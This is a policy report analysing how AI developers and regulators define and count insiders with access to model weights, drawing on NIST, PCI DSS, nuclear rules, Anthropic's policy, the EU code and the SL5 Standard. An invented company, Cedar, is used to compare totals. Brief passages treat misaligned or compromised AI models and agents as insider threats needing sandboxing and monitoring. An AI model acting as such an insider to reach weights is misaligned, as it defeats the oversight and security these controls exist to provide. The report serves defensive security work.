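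By then the disagreement was mostly about data-centre security. Another commenter argued that physical access to a server is much less useful than Habryka thought. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, is designed so that no Amazon employee can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm had examined that claim and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unrestricted physical access have a long history of breaking hardware security. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on the protections data centres would need against such attacks, most of which he believed weren't yet standard.

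Holden conceded that his reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for a clearer policy. Habryka agreed that a theft of this kind was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also thought Anthropic could reasonably leave big American competitors out of its promise if it did so openly. He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his interpretation.

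A company that publishes a count of people with access has an incentive to define access narrowly, because a smaller count looks better. But if it promises to stop everyone except people with access, a broad definition leaves it with fewer attackers to stop. A company that had to use the same definition for both would have less reason to make it too narrow or too broad. If Anthropic had published a count alongside its exception, readers would have known whether "sophisticated insider" meant 50 people or 3,000.

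### Anthropic's wording in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, no longer defines a sophisticated insider. Holden had written during the dispute that so much specific detail was probably a bad idea. The new version mostly replaces lists of required controls with arguments that a developer should be able to make.

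For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should be able to argue that theft of the weights won't make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could automate AI research, the argument must also cover malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. The policy specifically mentions employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", along with the most privileged technical staff. This resembles the nuclear rule, which covers managers because of the orders they can give.

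Under the new version's recommendations for the industry, for automated research, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Anthropic's threat model might therefore exclude a cloud company such as Google if it joined such a regime, even if just as many Google employees could reach the machines. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone.

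Anthropic kept the old definition in its February 2026 risk report. The company still aimed to protect weights from corporate espionage, but excluded sophisticated insiders from that aim. A footnote defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request time-limited access. Another appendix in the report describes the excluded group as "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", and doesn't mention insiders who can request time-limited access.

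The omission could greatly change how many people count as insiders. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access to its weights with temporary access that requires a written justification and a colleague's approval. Suppose 60 researchers can request access to the relevant systems and none has it permanently. All 60 are sophisticated insiders under the footnote, but none is if the other appendix is meant as a definition.

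The risk report also describes controls that should make some kinds of access easy to count. A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain them, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The approvals would give Anthropic a list of everyone granted access, but the list would omit a data-centre technician who tampered with a server, because he would never have submitted a request.

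### Four groups of people in the EU code

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its chapter on safety and security, which dates from July 2025. Appendix 4 lists the security measures that signatories (the companies that sign the code) are expected to take. It refers to weights as "model parameters" and deals with four groups of people in four different places:

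- **People authorised to access the weights.** The company must explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multifactor authentication, and check it at least every six months, the same interval as in PCI DSS.
- **People with "non-hardened interface-access".** The company must limit how many there are. Hardening an interface means making it harder to extract the weights through it, for example by limiting the rate of output.
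- **People who need a background check.** These are employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" the ability to read or change the weights, or similar access to the systems that control who can reach them.
- **People with physical access.** The company must allow only required personnel into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspect those places for anyone who shouldn't be there.

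The groups overlap, but none contains all the others. The table shows one plausible way to classify six people, assuming the researchers and the administrator work outside the restricted buildings.

| Person | Authorised for the weights | Non-hardened access | Background check | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who opens the weight files | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Researcher who uses only a restricted interface | Yes | No | Probably | No |
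| Researcher who can request temporary access | Not until approved | No | Yes | No |
| Administrator of the login system who can't open the weights | No | No | Yes | No |
| Electrician at the data centre | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Cloud company's server technician | Probably not | No | Unclear | Yes |

Of the four groups, the background-check group comes closest to matching the people with effective access. It includes the administrator, who would be missing from a list of approved weight users, and the researchers, whom NIST's definition of a privileged user leaves out. It also covers people who might obtain access later, so moving staff from permanent to temporary permissions wouldn't shrink it. Its weakness as a basis for counting is that companies could interpret "might reasonably obtain" differently. One could include anybody eligible to join the research team, and another only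 people with a request pending.

The wording is also unclear about cloud staff, who were the subject of the dispute at Anthropic. The background checks apply to employees and contractors. A Google technician isn't Anthropic's employee, and whether he is its contractor may depend on the interpretation of the agreement between the two companies. The rule on physical access covers him more clearly, since it concerns buildings and doesn't mention who employs the people in them.

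Only one of the four groups includes software. A coding agent that loads the weights needs explicit authorisation, as a person does, but the limit on non-hardened access applies to "people", so a company could report a lower number by replacing ten engineers with ten agents. The code does treat models as a possible insider threat and requires companies to isolate them in sandboxes.

The limit on non-hardened access is the measure most like RAND's caps and the only one in Appendix 4 that concerns a number of people. But the appendix doesn't set a maximum or specify how much hardening is enough. Suppose Alder and Birch both move their 40 researchers to an interface that lets each of them take out one gigabyte a day. Alder calls it hardened, because one researcher would need almost three years to remove a one-terabyte model. Birch disagrees, because all 40 accounts together could do it in 25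 days. Alder therefore reports that none of these researchers has non-hardened access, and Birch reports that all 40 do.

The set of covered models can change too. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If a company reported everyone with access to any covered model, its total could fall because a competitor had released the weights of a more capable model, even though nobody at the company had lost access.

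### Whether the code requires a total

Neither Appendix 4 nor the code's commitment on reporting asks a company how many people are in any of these groups. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory normally gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report that covers:

- which attackers the company is trying to stop, including insiders;
- all of the security measures it has put in place;
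- how those measures achieve its goal, and how far they match relevant standards or guidance.

A company could apparently satisfy the second item by writing that it limits the number of people with non-hardened access. The reporting rules don't require it to state the number.

A company might not have to limit the number of people with access to its model weights. The code (Samwald et al.) allows a company to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the change in its report. Here, the objective is to reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts. A company could argue that closely monitoring 300 people reduces that risk as much as a limit of 50 would. That may be right, but a regulator would find the monitoring harder to check than a head count.

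The third item could introduce numbers indirectly, because the code cites RAND's study of weight security as an example of relevant guidance. A company that claimed to match RAND's SL3 would be claiming to meet its caps of 100, 50 and 20 people, and the AI Office could reasonably ask for the figures behind that claim. A company that compared itself with a different standard might not be asked for them.

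The reports would be a convenient place for a count if the EU decided to ask for one. A company must normally send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, which matches the interval for checking who has access. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security laws require, and the public gets at most a summary. A company could therefore give the regulator an exact number for each group without publishing it.

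The appendix also requires companies to keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights. This would help make such a count complete, because a company could check who can open each copy instead of starting from a list of people. The method works only if the register lists every copy, which is hard to guarantee because anyone with access to the weights can duplicate them.

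### Other developers and published numbers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published safety policies as of December 2025. It found measures on weight security in eleven of them, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The exception was the policy of the Korean company Naver. The report describes these measures as preventing access by "unauthorized actors", which does not limit how many people a company can authorise.

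The policies generally call for stronger security as models become more dangerous, but companies set different thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's scenarios include small groups of low- or moderately skilled people who manage complex laboratory work. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

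These differences would affect a count even if everyone agreed on the meaning of access. Two companies could build equally capable models, and only one might decide that its model had crossed a threshold and needed tighter security. Its count might then be much lower, but a reader comparing the two counts couldn't tell whether the gap came from better security or an earlier threshold. For a count to be useful, the company would need to state which model it covers and what level of protection applies to that model.

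In the change log for version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic refers to a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, but gives no number. Neither version 3.4 of the policy nor the appendix on weight security in the February 2026 risk report includes a count of people with access to the weights. The figures of 50 to 100 and 2,000 to 3,000 came from Habryka, who has never worked from Anthropic's access records, so they shouldn't be cited as the company's own.

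In the policy, Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. This figure is a minimum for access to the reports, so it doesn't show how many people can access the weights. For the reports, a high number is desirable because more employees can object if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic has also published rough counts of other people with special access. In the February report, it disclosed that a few hundred users, excluding those in certain government settings, were exempt from the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later risk report described how "a few contractors" at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a login key and use models outside their assigned work.

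If Anthropic can publish the approximate number of people exempt from its filters, it could probably do the same for people who can open or copy its weights. The number would be more useful in a risk report, because Anthropic commits either to keep its practice in line with the safety measures it describes there or to track and report noteworthy changes. If Anthropic reported that 50 people could open the weights and the number later rose to 200, it would have to disclose the increase, provided it considered the change noteworthy and still counted people the same way.

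## Adapting SP 800-53 to model weights

Developers that want to count people the same way could agree on an *overlay*, a document that adapts SP 800-53 to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance on how to apply them, and set values for their blanks. If Alder and Birch had to follow an overlay that filled the blank in AC-6(5) with "engineers who deploy code to the weight servers", Alder could no longer leave those engineers out of its count, and an assessor could report it if it did.

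An overlay can specify some details of a count and leave others to each company. A non-profit task force and NIST are each developing an overlay for AI.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay for the highest of RAND's five security levels (SL5). *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the task force as a cross-industry effort, founded in March 2025, whose technical group of 100 includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project of a US non-profit. The task force wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch that protection on within six months of deciding to.

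Version 0.1 of the standard came out in March 2026, and the task force revised it on 4 June. It has 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's 20 families, chosen because they concern things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. Each entry reprints NIST's wording and adds the task force's guidance, sometimes with values for the blanks NIST leaves. Where the standard gives no value, the organisation chooses its own.

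The March text omits AC-2 and AC-6, the controls that matter most for a list of accounts. Its four access controls deal with two-person approval and the flow of data. The task force plans to build the full overlay on a Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP's strictest baseline, which would add both missing controls. But FedRAMP's part wouldn't settle who is privileged, because FedRAMP sets no value for AC-6(5).

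### A level for every position

The standard's main contribution to counting is in PS-2, a personnel security control. NIST's wording requires an organisation to give every position a risk designation, set screening criteria for the people who fill it, and review the designations at an interval the organisation chooses. The task force sets the interval at once a year, and also requires a review whenever a job's duties or access change significantly. It uses five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, as the risk designations, and assigns them based on a position's access to covered models (the models that need SL5 protection) and to security-critical infrastructure.

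| Level | Access, as described in the standard | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Not described | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Not described | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Not described | Acknowledging two-person approval, giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodian of the weights, in a compartmented role | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

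One clear advantage of PS-2 over NIST's definition of a privileged user is that every position must have a level. A company can therefore place a job too low but can't leave it out, and the five totals should add up to its number of positions. The standard also assigns levels to the staff of outside developers, whom a company might otherwise forget.

The unit is a position, though, so a company would still have to convert its list into people, since one job may have six holders and another may be vacant. AI agents don't hold positions and so have no level, even though the SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* treats misaligned or compromised models as a form of insider threat.

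The larger difficulty is that the standard describes only the top and bottom levels. It refers readers to a separate SenL Framework Document, dated November 2025, for detailed definitions, access criteria and the treatment of unusual cases. In a forum comment, a user posting as luiscosio (apparently Luis Cosio, one of the standard's authors) described the framework as a published way to label a lab's assets by sensitivity, including weights, training data and tools for AI agents. The label determines who may use an asset and how closely the lab monitors them.

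Keeping the definitions in a separate document is reasonable, since the task force can correct them without reissuing the whole standard. But anyone reporting a count of SenL-5 positions then has to cite the edition of the framework as well as the version of the standard. If a new edition moved login administrators from SenL-4 to SenL-5, every company's total would rise even though nobody had gained access.

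### Who may enter without an escort

Under PE-2(3), each organisation chooses what qualifies people to enter without an escort. The task force chooses a clearance and specifies SenL-5.

Two authorised people must be present at all times in *Red Zones*, areas built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Anyone below SenL-5, including a vendor or a SenL-4 employee, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log everything the visitor does.

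A company could count these people from its door records, but there may be many more of them than the phrase "weight custodian" suggests. The weights are in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated sections of a larger network that has no outside connections. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* requires all of that network's hardware and access points, including any in remote offices, to be inside Red Zones. A researcher who uses the network but never accesses an enclave therefore still works in a Red Zone and needs either SenL-5 or an escort.

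Suppose 20 people at a company handle the weights and another 300 use only the wider network. If the company escorts the 300, it has 20 people at SenL-5, but each of them has to supervise 15 colleagues. If it gives everyone SenL-5, it has 320. Most companies would probably end up closer to 320, because few could spare their weight custodians as escorts. The SenL-5 total would then mostly measure how many people can enter the room unescorted. That is worth knowing, but it needs to be reported separately from the number who can copy a model.

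The enclaves also change what counts as access to the weights. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in them, and nobody may write code interactively inside one. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. If Alder adopted this design, its 40 researchers would submit code instead of opening the weight files. The number of people who read the files directly might fall close to zero, but the people who test and sign the researchers' code would become much more important. A count that left out the signers would understate Alder's risk.

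The boundary of a Weight Enclave isn't settled either. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include whether an enclave must be physically separate at the level of a rack, a room or a building. A technician repairing the cooling system beside a locked rack would be outside a rack-level enclave but inside a room-level or building-level one. The standard also lets a company's own security officer certify its Red Zones, and the task force lists how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation as an open question.

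### Two routes for vetting staff

The March text had one procedure for vetting staff. Everyone completed a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances but checked against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The company also interviewed people at SenL-4 and SenL-5 and their references. According to the text, private vetting is inherently limited, and companies might need the government's help against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

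In June, the task force turned that suggestion into a route of its own. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, the revised guidance for PS-3, sets out two paths that are still in development:

- A company can form a partnership with the government, which would investigate the staff and decide whom to trust. The task force considers this the stronger option but notes that it may require new legal authority.
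- A company can use the SenL framework, which doesn't depend on the government but would work better if the government shared information.

Companies on the SenL path would still repeat the checks at set intervals, ranging from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. Companies in a government partnership would follow the government's schedule.

The change is sensible for security, since a private firm is unlikely to detect a trained spy by checking references, but it makes counting a little harder. If Alder uses the government route and Birch uses SenL, a count of people who have passed SenL-5 vetting might be zero at Alder and 20 at Birch, even though both have the same jobs. Counting people in SenL-5 *positions* would avoid this, as long as companies on the government route still classified their jobs by level.

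The June guidance also requires people with unescorted access to *Weight Enclaves* to be vetted in proportion to their access, while the architecture overview still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to *Red Zones*. Both rules can apply at once, but they cover different groups, and a company could truthfully report the size of either group as its number of people with unescorted access.

### Which models are covered

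All of these levels depend on which models a company decides to protect. The task force defines covered models as frontier models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". This is effectively another organisation-defined parameter, though it isn't labelled as one, and it affects the count more than any of the parameters the standard fills in.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have a new model and last year's model, which is nearly as capable. At both companies, 25 of the 40 researchers work on the new model and 15 work only on the old one. Alder designates only the new model, and Birch designates both. Even if they apply the SenL definitions identically, Alder will leave 15 researchers out of its count whom Birch includes.

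The US government's category of "covered frontier model" can't currently serve as a shared boundary. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry didn't know the thresholds. Under an order from June, the benchmarking process may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. A company might be told that its model is covered, but a reader couldn't check whether a rival's model should have been covered too. Publishing the names of the models would be simpler for a public count.

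### NIST's own AI overlays

NIST has been working on Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) since 2025. It renamed the project COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives model weights as an example of a component the overlays will address.

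The latest draft on that page is much less relevant to counting who can access model weights. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, for example to forecast when machinery will fail or to screen job applicants. The outline refers to "model artifacts" but never to model weights. Its list of controls doesn't include AC-2, though NIST presents the list as incomplete.

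AC-6 is on the list, with new guidance but no new parameter values. The base control has no parameters to set, and the outline doesn't mention the enhancements that have them, such as AC-6(5) and AC-6(7). Both are in the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes an organisation has already implemented, so Alder would keep its existing narrow list of privileged roles.

The guidance on AC-6 would still help a developer count the programs that can reach its weights. It applies least privilege to AI agents and other software as well as to people. Under it, organisations should consider giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own unshared identity. A developer that did this could report the number of programs with access separately from its staff. The SL5 Standard's levels don't provide that number because they belong to positions.

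Even where NIST's outline fills a blank, it may leave part of the decision to the organisation. For vulnerability scanning, it calls for a scan at deployment, another after significant changes to the model, and more at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". This is reasonable for scanning because some systems need it more often than others. But a similar value for AC-6(5), such as "administrators and other roles based on risk", would still leave Alder and Birch to decide for themselves which other roles to include.

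NIST plans a more relevant volume on security controls for AI developers. It would link the catalogue to NIST's existing advice on secure development, which identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security. But the work depends on resources, and the schedule has already slipped. NIST aimed to publish a first draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the fiscal third quarter, which ended in June, and in late October the project page still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027. Organisations will be able to adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like, so a shared definition would bind a developer only if a regulator, a customer or an industry agreement required it.

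### The blanks that remain

A common count wouldn't need values for most of the catalogue. It would need them for a few controls that neither overlay has settled.

| Control | What remains open | What a common value would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2 | Criteria for joining a role, and how often to review accounts | Whether people who can request temporary access belong to the role |
| AC-3(2) | Actions that need two people | Whether these include copying weights and signing code |
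| AC-3(11) | Types of information to restrict | Whether "model weights" includes backups, partial copies and earlier versions |
| AC-6(5) | People or roles allowed privileged accounts | Whether researchers, code signers and login administrators are all included |
| AC-6(7) | Which roles to review, and how often | Whether the review covers everyone named in AC-6(5) |
| PE-2(3) | The physical boundary, although SL5 sets the clearance | Whether an enclave is a rack, a room or a building |

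Changing AC-6(5) would make the most difference. An overlay could fill in its list of permitted personnel or roles with people who can read, copy or change the weights, people who run the servers and networks that hold them, people who control logins or encryption keys, and people who deploy or sign code that runs on those systems. Alder and Birch would then both report 65 people. The overlay could also reduce later disputes by naming jobs that always count, as the nuclear rules do.

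An organization needs to decide which models a published total covers, whether the total counts people or accounts, and what date it describes, but SP 800-53 has no organization-defined parameters for these decisions. An overlay can add guidance on them, and it would also have to require organizations to report the total.

This adaptation might be quicker to make in the next version of the SL5 Standard than in NIST's series. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for prospective researchers, lists a new version among the task force's projects, along with work with NIST and AI labs on voluntary industry standards. The labs know best which jobs can reach their weights, so their help would make the list of roles more accurate. But they would also be influencing how large their own published counts look, which is a reason to have someone else approve the final wording.

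## One invented developer counted under each definition

Anyone writing a common definition will have to choose between wordings that give very different totals for the same company. To compare them, suppose an AI developer called Cedar has 493 people with some connection to the weights of its newest model. Cedar and all its numbers are invented, and nobody belongs to more than one group.

| Group | People | Who they are |
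|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Storage administrators who can read the weights |
| B | 40 | Researchers who can read the weight files directly |
| C | 300 | Researchers who run jobs on machines that load the weights but can't read the files |
| D | 25 | Administrators who can grant access |
| E | 6 | Custodians of the encryption keys |
| F | 30 | Security staff |
| G | 80 | Data-centre technicians with unescorted physical access |

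Another 15 accounts belong to software that can read the weights, such as the programs that load the model to answer customers' questions.

A few details of Cedar's set-up affect the results. The stored weight files are encrypted, and the key custodians can't reach them. The security staff are guards who stay outside the server rooms, while the technicians work inside. Neither has a login. Group C's jobs go through an interface that is supposed to limit how much data comes out.

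Each row of the next table is one reading of one definition, with the number of people it includes from each group.

| Definition and reading | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: security functions only | 12 | – | – | 25 | 6 | – | – | **43** |
| NIST: weight reading is also a privileged role | 12 | 40 | – | 25 | 6 | – | – | **83** |
| PCI DSS: direct access | 12 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – | **52** |
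| PCI DSS: six-monthly review | 12 | 40 | 300 | 25 | 6 | – | – | **383** |
| Nuclear test | 12 | 40 | – | 25 | – | 30 | 80 | **187** |
| Nuclear test: key custodians added | 12 | 40 | – | 25 | 6 | 30 | 80 | **193** |
| Nuclear test: group C's jobs could also extract the weights | 12 | 40 | 300 | 25 | 6 | 30 | 80 | **493** |
| Anthropic: authorised access to the weights | 12 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – | **52** |
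| Anthropic: access to systems that process the weights | 12 | 40 | 300 | 25 | – | – | 80 | **457** |
| EU code: non-hardened access | 12 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – | **52** |
| EU code: background checks | 12 | 40 | – | 25 | 6 | – | – | **83** |

The largest total is more than eleven times the smallest, and only the 12 storage administrators are in every count.

### People who can open the files

PCI DSS, Anthropic's wording and the EU code can all give a count of 52, made up in each case of the storage administrators and the researchers in group B.

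Under PCI DSS, Cedar would count the 52 people who can reach the stored data without going through an application. But it couldn't report 52 if it complied with the standard, because the rule in WithPCI's *7.2.6 All user access to query repositories of stored cardholder data* reserves direct access for administrators. Cedar would have to move its 40 researchers to an application, which would cut the count to 12.

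On Holden's reading of Anthropic's wording, a "sophisticated insider" has authorised access to the weights, which gives a count of 52 for Cedar. This total falls within the 50 to 100 people Habryka had expected at Anthropic, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

The EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), limits how many people have "non-hardened interface-access" to the weights. People who can open the files face none of the restrictions that hardening adds, so groups A and B count. Group C is excluded only if Cedar's interface limits the output. If it doesn't, the group's 300 researchers also have non-hardened access, and the count is 352.

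RAND's SL3 benchmark would allow 50 people to work directly with the weights and 100 to use a restricted interface. Cedar therefore has two people too many with direct access and 200 too many on the interface.

### People who control access

NIST defines privileged users by the security functions they may perform, which gives 43 people at Cedar:

- The 12 storage administrators count because they administer systems, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi lists as a privileged role.
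- The 25 administrators in group D count because they set other people's permissions. *AC-6 Least Privilege*, a copy of NIST's control, gives this as an example of a security function.
- The 6 key custodians count because they manage encryption keys, one of the privileged functions in STIGViewer's *Prohibit Non-privileged Users from Executing Privileged Functions*.

Researchers and technicians are not authorised to perform any of these functions.

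Cedar's 30 security staff are excluded only because they are guards. *AC-6 Least Privilege* lists "system security officers" among the people a company may authorise, and setting up intrusion detection among the functions it may authorise them to perform. If they configured alarms on the network, the count would be 73.

Cedar could also declare reading the weights a privileged role, which would add the 40 researchers in group B and bring the count to 83. NIST's wording on STIG Viewer supports this interpretation but doesn't require it, so both 43 and 83 are correct.

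The EU code's rule on background checks covers the same 83 people. Groups A and B can read the weights, and groups D and E work on systems that manage access to them.

This agreement is partly luck, because the EU rule, unlike NIST's definition, also covers people who "might reasonably obtain" access. If Cedar often promoted researchers from group C to group B, it might have to check all 300 researchers in group C, which would raise the EU count to 383 without changing NIST's.

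### People around the machines

The six-monthly review in PCI DSS gives a count of 383 because it covers every user account on the systems in scope. Group C's accounts are on machines that load the weights, group D's are on the login system and group E's are on the key-management system.

The 383 excludes the technicians and guards because they have no accounts to review, even though a technician could carry off a drive. If Cedar gave all 80 technicians a maintenance login, the total would rise to 463.

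The count under Anthropic's wording is 457 if "access to systems that process model weights" is read literally. Group C runs jobs on those systems, group D can give itself access to them and group G can walk up to them. The key custodians and guards can do none of these things. But the policy didn't define "access", so Cedar might argue that sending a job to a machine isn't access to it, which would exclude group C and reduce the count to 157.

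Holden expected people inside Anthropic to outnumber outsiders under the definition, and the same pattern would hold at Cedar even on the broad reading. If a cloud company employed all 80 technicians, the other 377 people would still work for Cedar. A developer whose model ran in dozens of data centres might have far more outsiders.

The choice of reading also changes how many people the company's security promise covers. If Cedar, like Anthropic, promised protection against basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, it would be promising protection against 441 of the 493 people on the narrow reading and 36 on the broad one. Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second risk report.

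The nuclear test counts 187 people. It includes groups A and B because they can open the files without supervision, the nearest equivalent of unescorted access to nuclear material, and the technicians because they have unescorted access to the machines. The guards count because the rule, as published by eCFR, includes every position in the security force. Group D counts under the general test of ability because an administrator who can grant herself access could steal the weights alone.

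The nuclear rule leaves out the 6 key custodians, because a custodian needs someone else to supply the encrypted files and everyone who could do that is already on the list. A rule that also counted pairs of people who could steal the weights only by working together would add all 6 and bring the total to 193, since a technician could remove an encrypted drive and a custodian could decrypt it.

The total rises from 193 to 493 if the interface has a flaw that lets group C's jobs write the weights to an outside server, because any of the group's 300 researchers could then steal them. Cedar might not know about the flaw, so it could report 193 in good faith and be wrong.

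A nuclear plant's second list covers the other jobs inside its barriers. NRC's *§ 11.7 Definitions* ties these jobs to the lower authorisation, NRC-R. If groups C and E worked inside Cedar's barriers, the second list would have 306 people and the two lists together would cover all 493. Publishing 187 and 306 separately would be much more informative than publishing only the total.

Cedar's roster has no executives, so its nuclear count is lower than it would be in practice. A real count would also include managers because of the orders they can give.

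### The 15 software accounts

These totals exclude the 15 software accounts. Adding those to the 52 people who can read the weights would give 67, but that figure would mix people with accounts and could undercount the accounts, since some of the 52 may have several each.

The rules differ on software accounts. The PCI requirements that WithPCI lists would require a separate review of the 15 accounts. The EU code would require Cedar to authorise them but would let it leave them out of its limit on non-hardened access. NIST's rules would treat them as privileged accounts if Cedar made weight reading a privileged role. The nuclear rule covers jobs held by individuals, so it would not cover these accounts.

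Anthropic's current policy may be moving towards counting some software as insiders. Version 3.4 describes a plan to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, including "humans as well as AI systems themselves". If Cedar defined insiders that way, any of the 15 accounts that belonged to an AI agent could count as one, while a simple backup program presumably wouldn't.

### Changing one fact at a time

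A useful count should fall when a company reduces the number of people who could take its weights. Cedar could move group B behind the same restricted interface as group C, so that those 40 researchers can no longer read the files. Or it could leave group B's access unchanged and require an escort for all 80 technicians.

| Count | Original | Group B behind the interface | Technicians escorted |
|---|---|---|---|
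| NIST: security functions | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| NIST: with weight reading | 83 | 43 | 83 |
| PCI DSS: direct access | 52 | 12 | 52 |
| PCI DSS: six-monthly review | 383 | 383 | 383 |
| Nuclear test | 187 | 147 | 107 |
| Nuclear test: with custodians | 193 | 153 | 113 |
| Nuclear test: with custodians and group C | 493 | 493 | 413 |
| Anthropic: authorised access | 52 | 12 | 52 |
| Anthropic: access to systems | 457 | 457 | 377 or 457 |
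| EU code: non-hardened access | 52 | 12 | 52 |
| EU code: background checks | 83 | 43 or 83 | 83 |

Moving group B behind the interface reduces most of the narrower counts by 40. NIST's count stays at 43 because it never included those researchers. The counts for the PCI review and the broad reading of Anthropic's wording also stay the same, because the researchers still have accounts on machines that process the weights. If a developer published only one of these three counts, readers would not see the improvement.

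The EU background-check count may or may not include the 40 researchers, who no longer have read access. If they can get it back by asking a manager, they "might reasonably obtain" it and Cedar should still check them.

The count of 493 stays the same when another 40 people move to the interface, because that row assumes that jobs sent through the interface could extract the weights. The nuclear count falls only if the interface prevents this, whereas the PCI count of direct access falls from 52 to 12 either way.

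Escorting the technicians affects only the nuclear counts and, perhaps, the broad reading of Anthropic's wording. An escorted technician might no longer have "access", but the wording also covers people who can request time-limited access, which a technician arguably does by booking a visit. If the guards act as escorts, they will have to enter the server rooms, which could add 30 people to either figure.

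The nuclear count falls by 80 although the same technicians still handle the same machines. If Cedar hired ten specialist escorts who could spot a technician removing the wrong drive, the escorts would need unescorted access themselves, so having better escorts would raise the total from 107 to 117.

### Scores on the five tests

The table scores each definition on the five questions from the start of the report. A score of 2 means the rules settle the question well enough that two companies like Cedar should give the same answer. A score of 1 means they settle part of it, and 0 means they leave it open. The scores are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several by a point.

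| Test | NIST | PCI DSS | Nuclear test | Anthropic's wording | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of access | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Date or period | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **8** | **5** | **3** | **5** |

On who sets the boundary, the nuclear rule gets 2 because the regulator names some of the jobs and makes the final decision about the rest. It would lose at least a point if AI developers adopted it without a regulator. PCI DSS gets 1 because an outside body defines the scope and an assessor can reject an exclusion, but two assessors might disagree about the same network. The EU code also comes from outside, but it gets 1 because each company has to interpret "non-hardened" and "might reasonably obtain". NIST gets 0 because Cedar can choose between 43 and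 83, and Anthropic gets 0 because it wrote its own wording.

PCI DSS scores 2 on **unit** because it gives each user a unique ID, includes outside staff and reviews software separately. NIST scores 1 because it defines both privileged users and privileged accounts without specifying which to count. The nuclear rule, Anthropic's wording and the EU code also score 1. The nuclear rule lists jobs, which a company can convert into people, but it omits software. Anthropic's wording is about people but doesn't make clear whether they include a cloud company's staff. The EU code is equally unclear about its background checks, although it mentions contractors.

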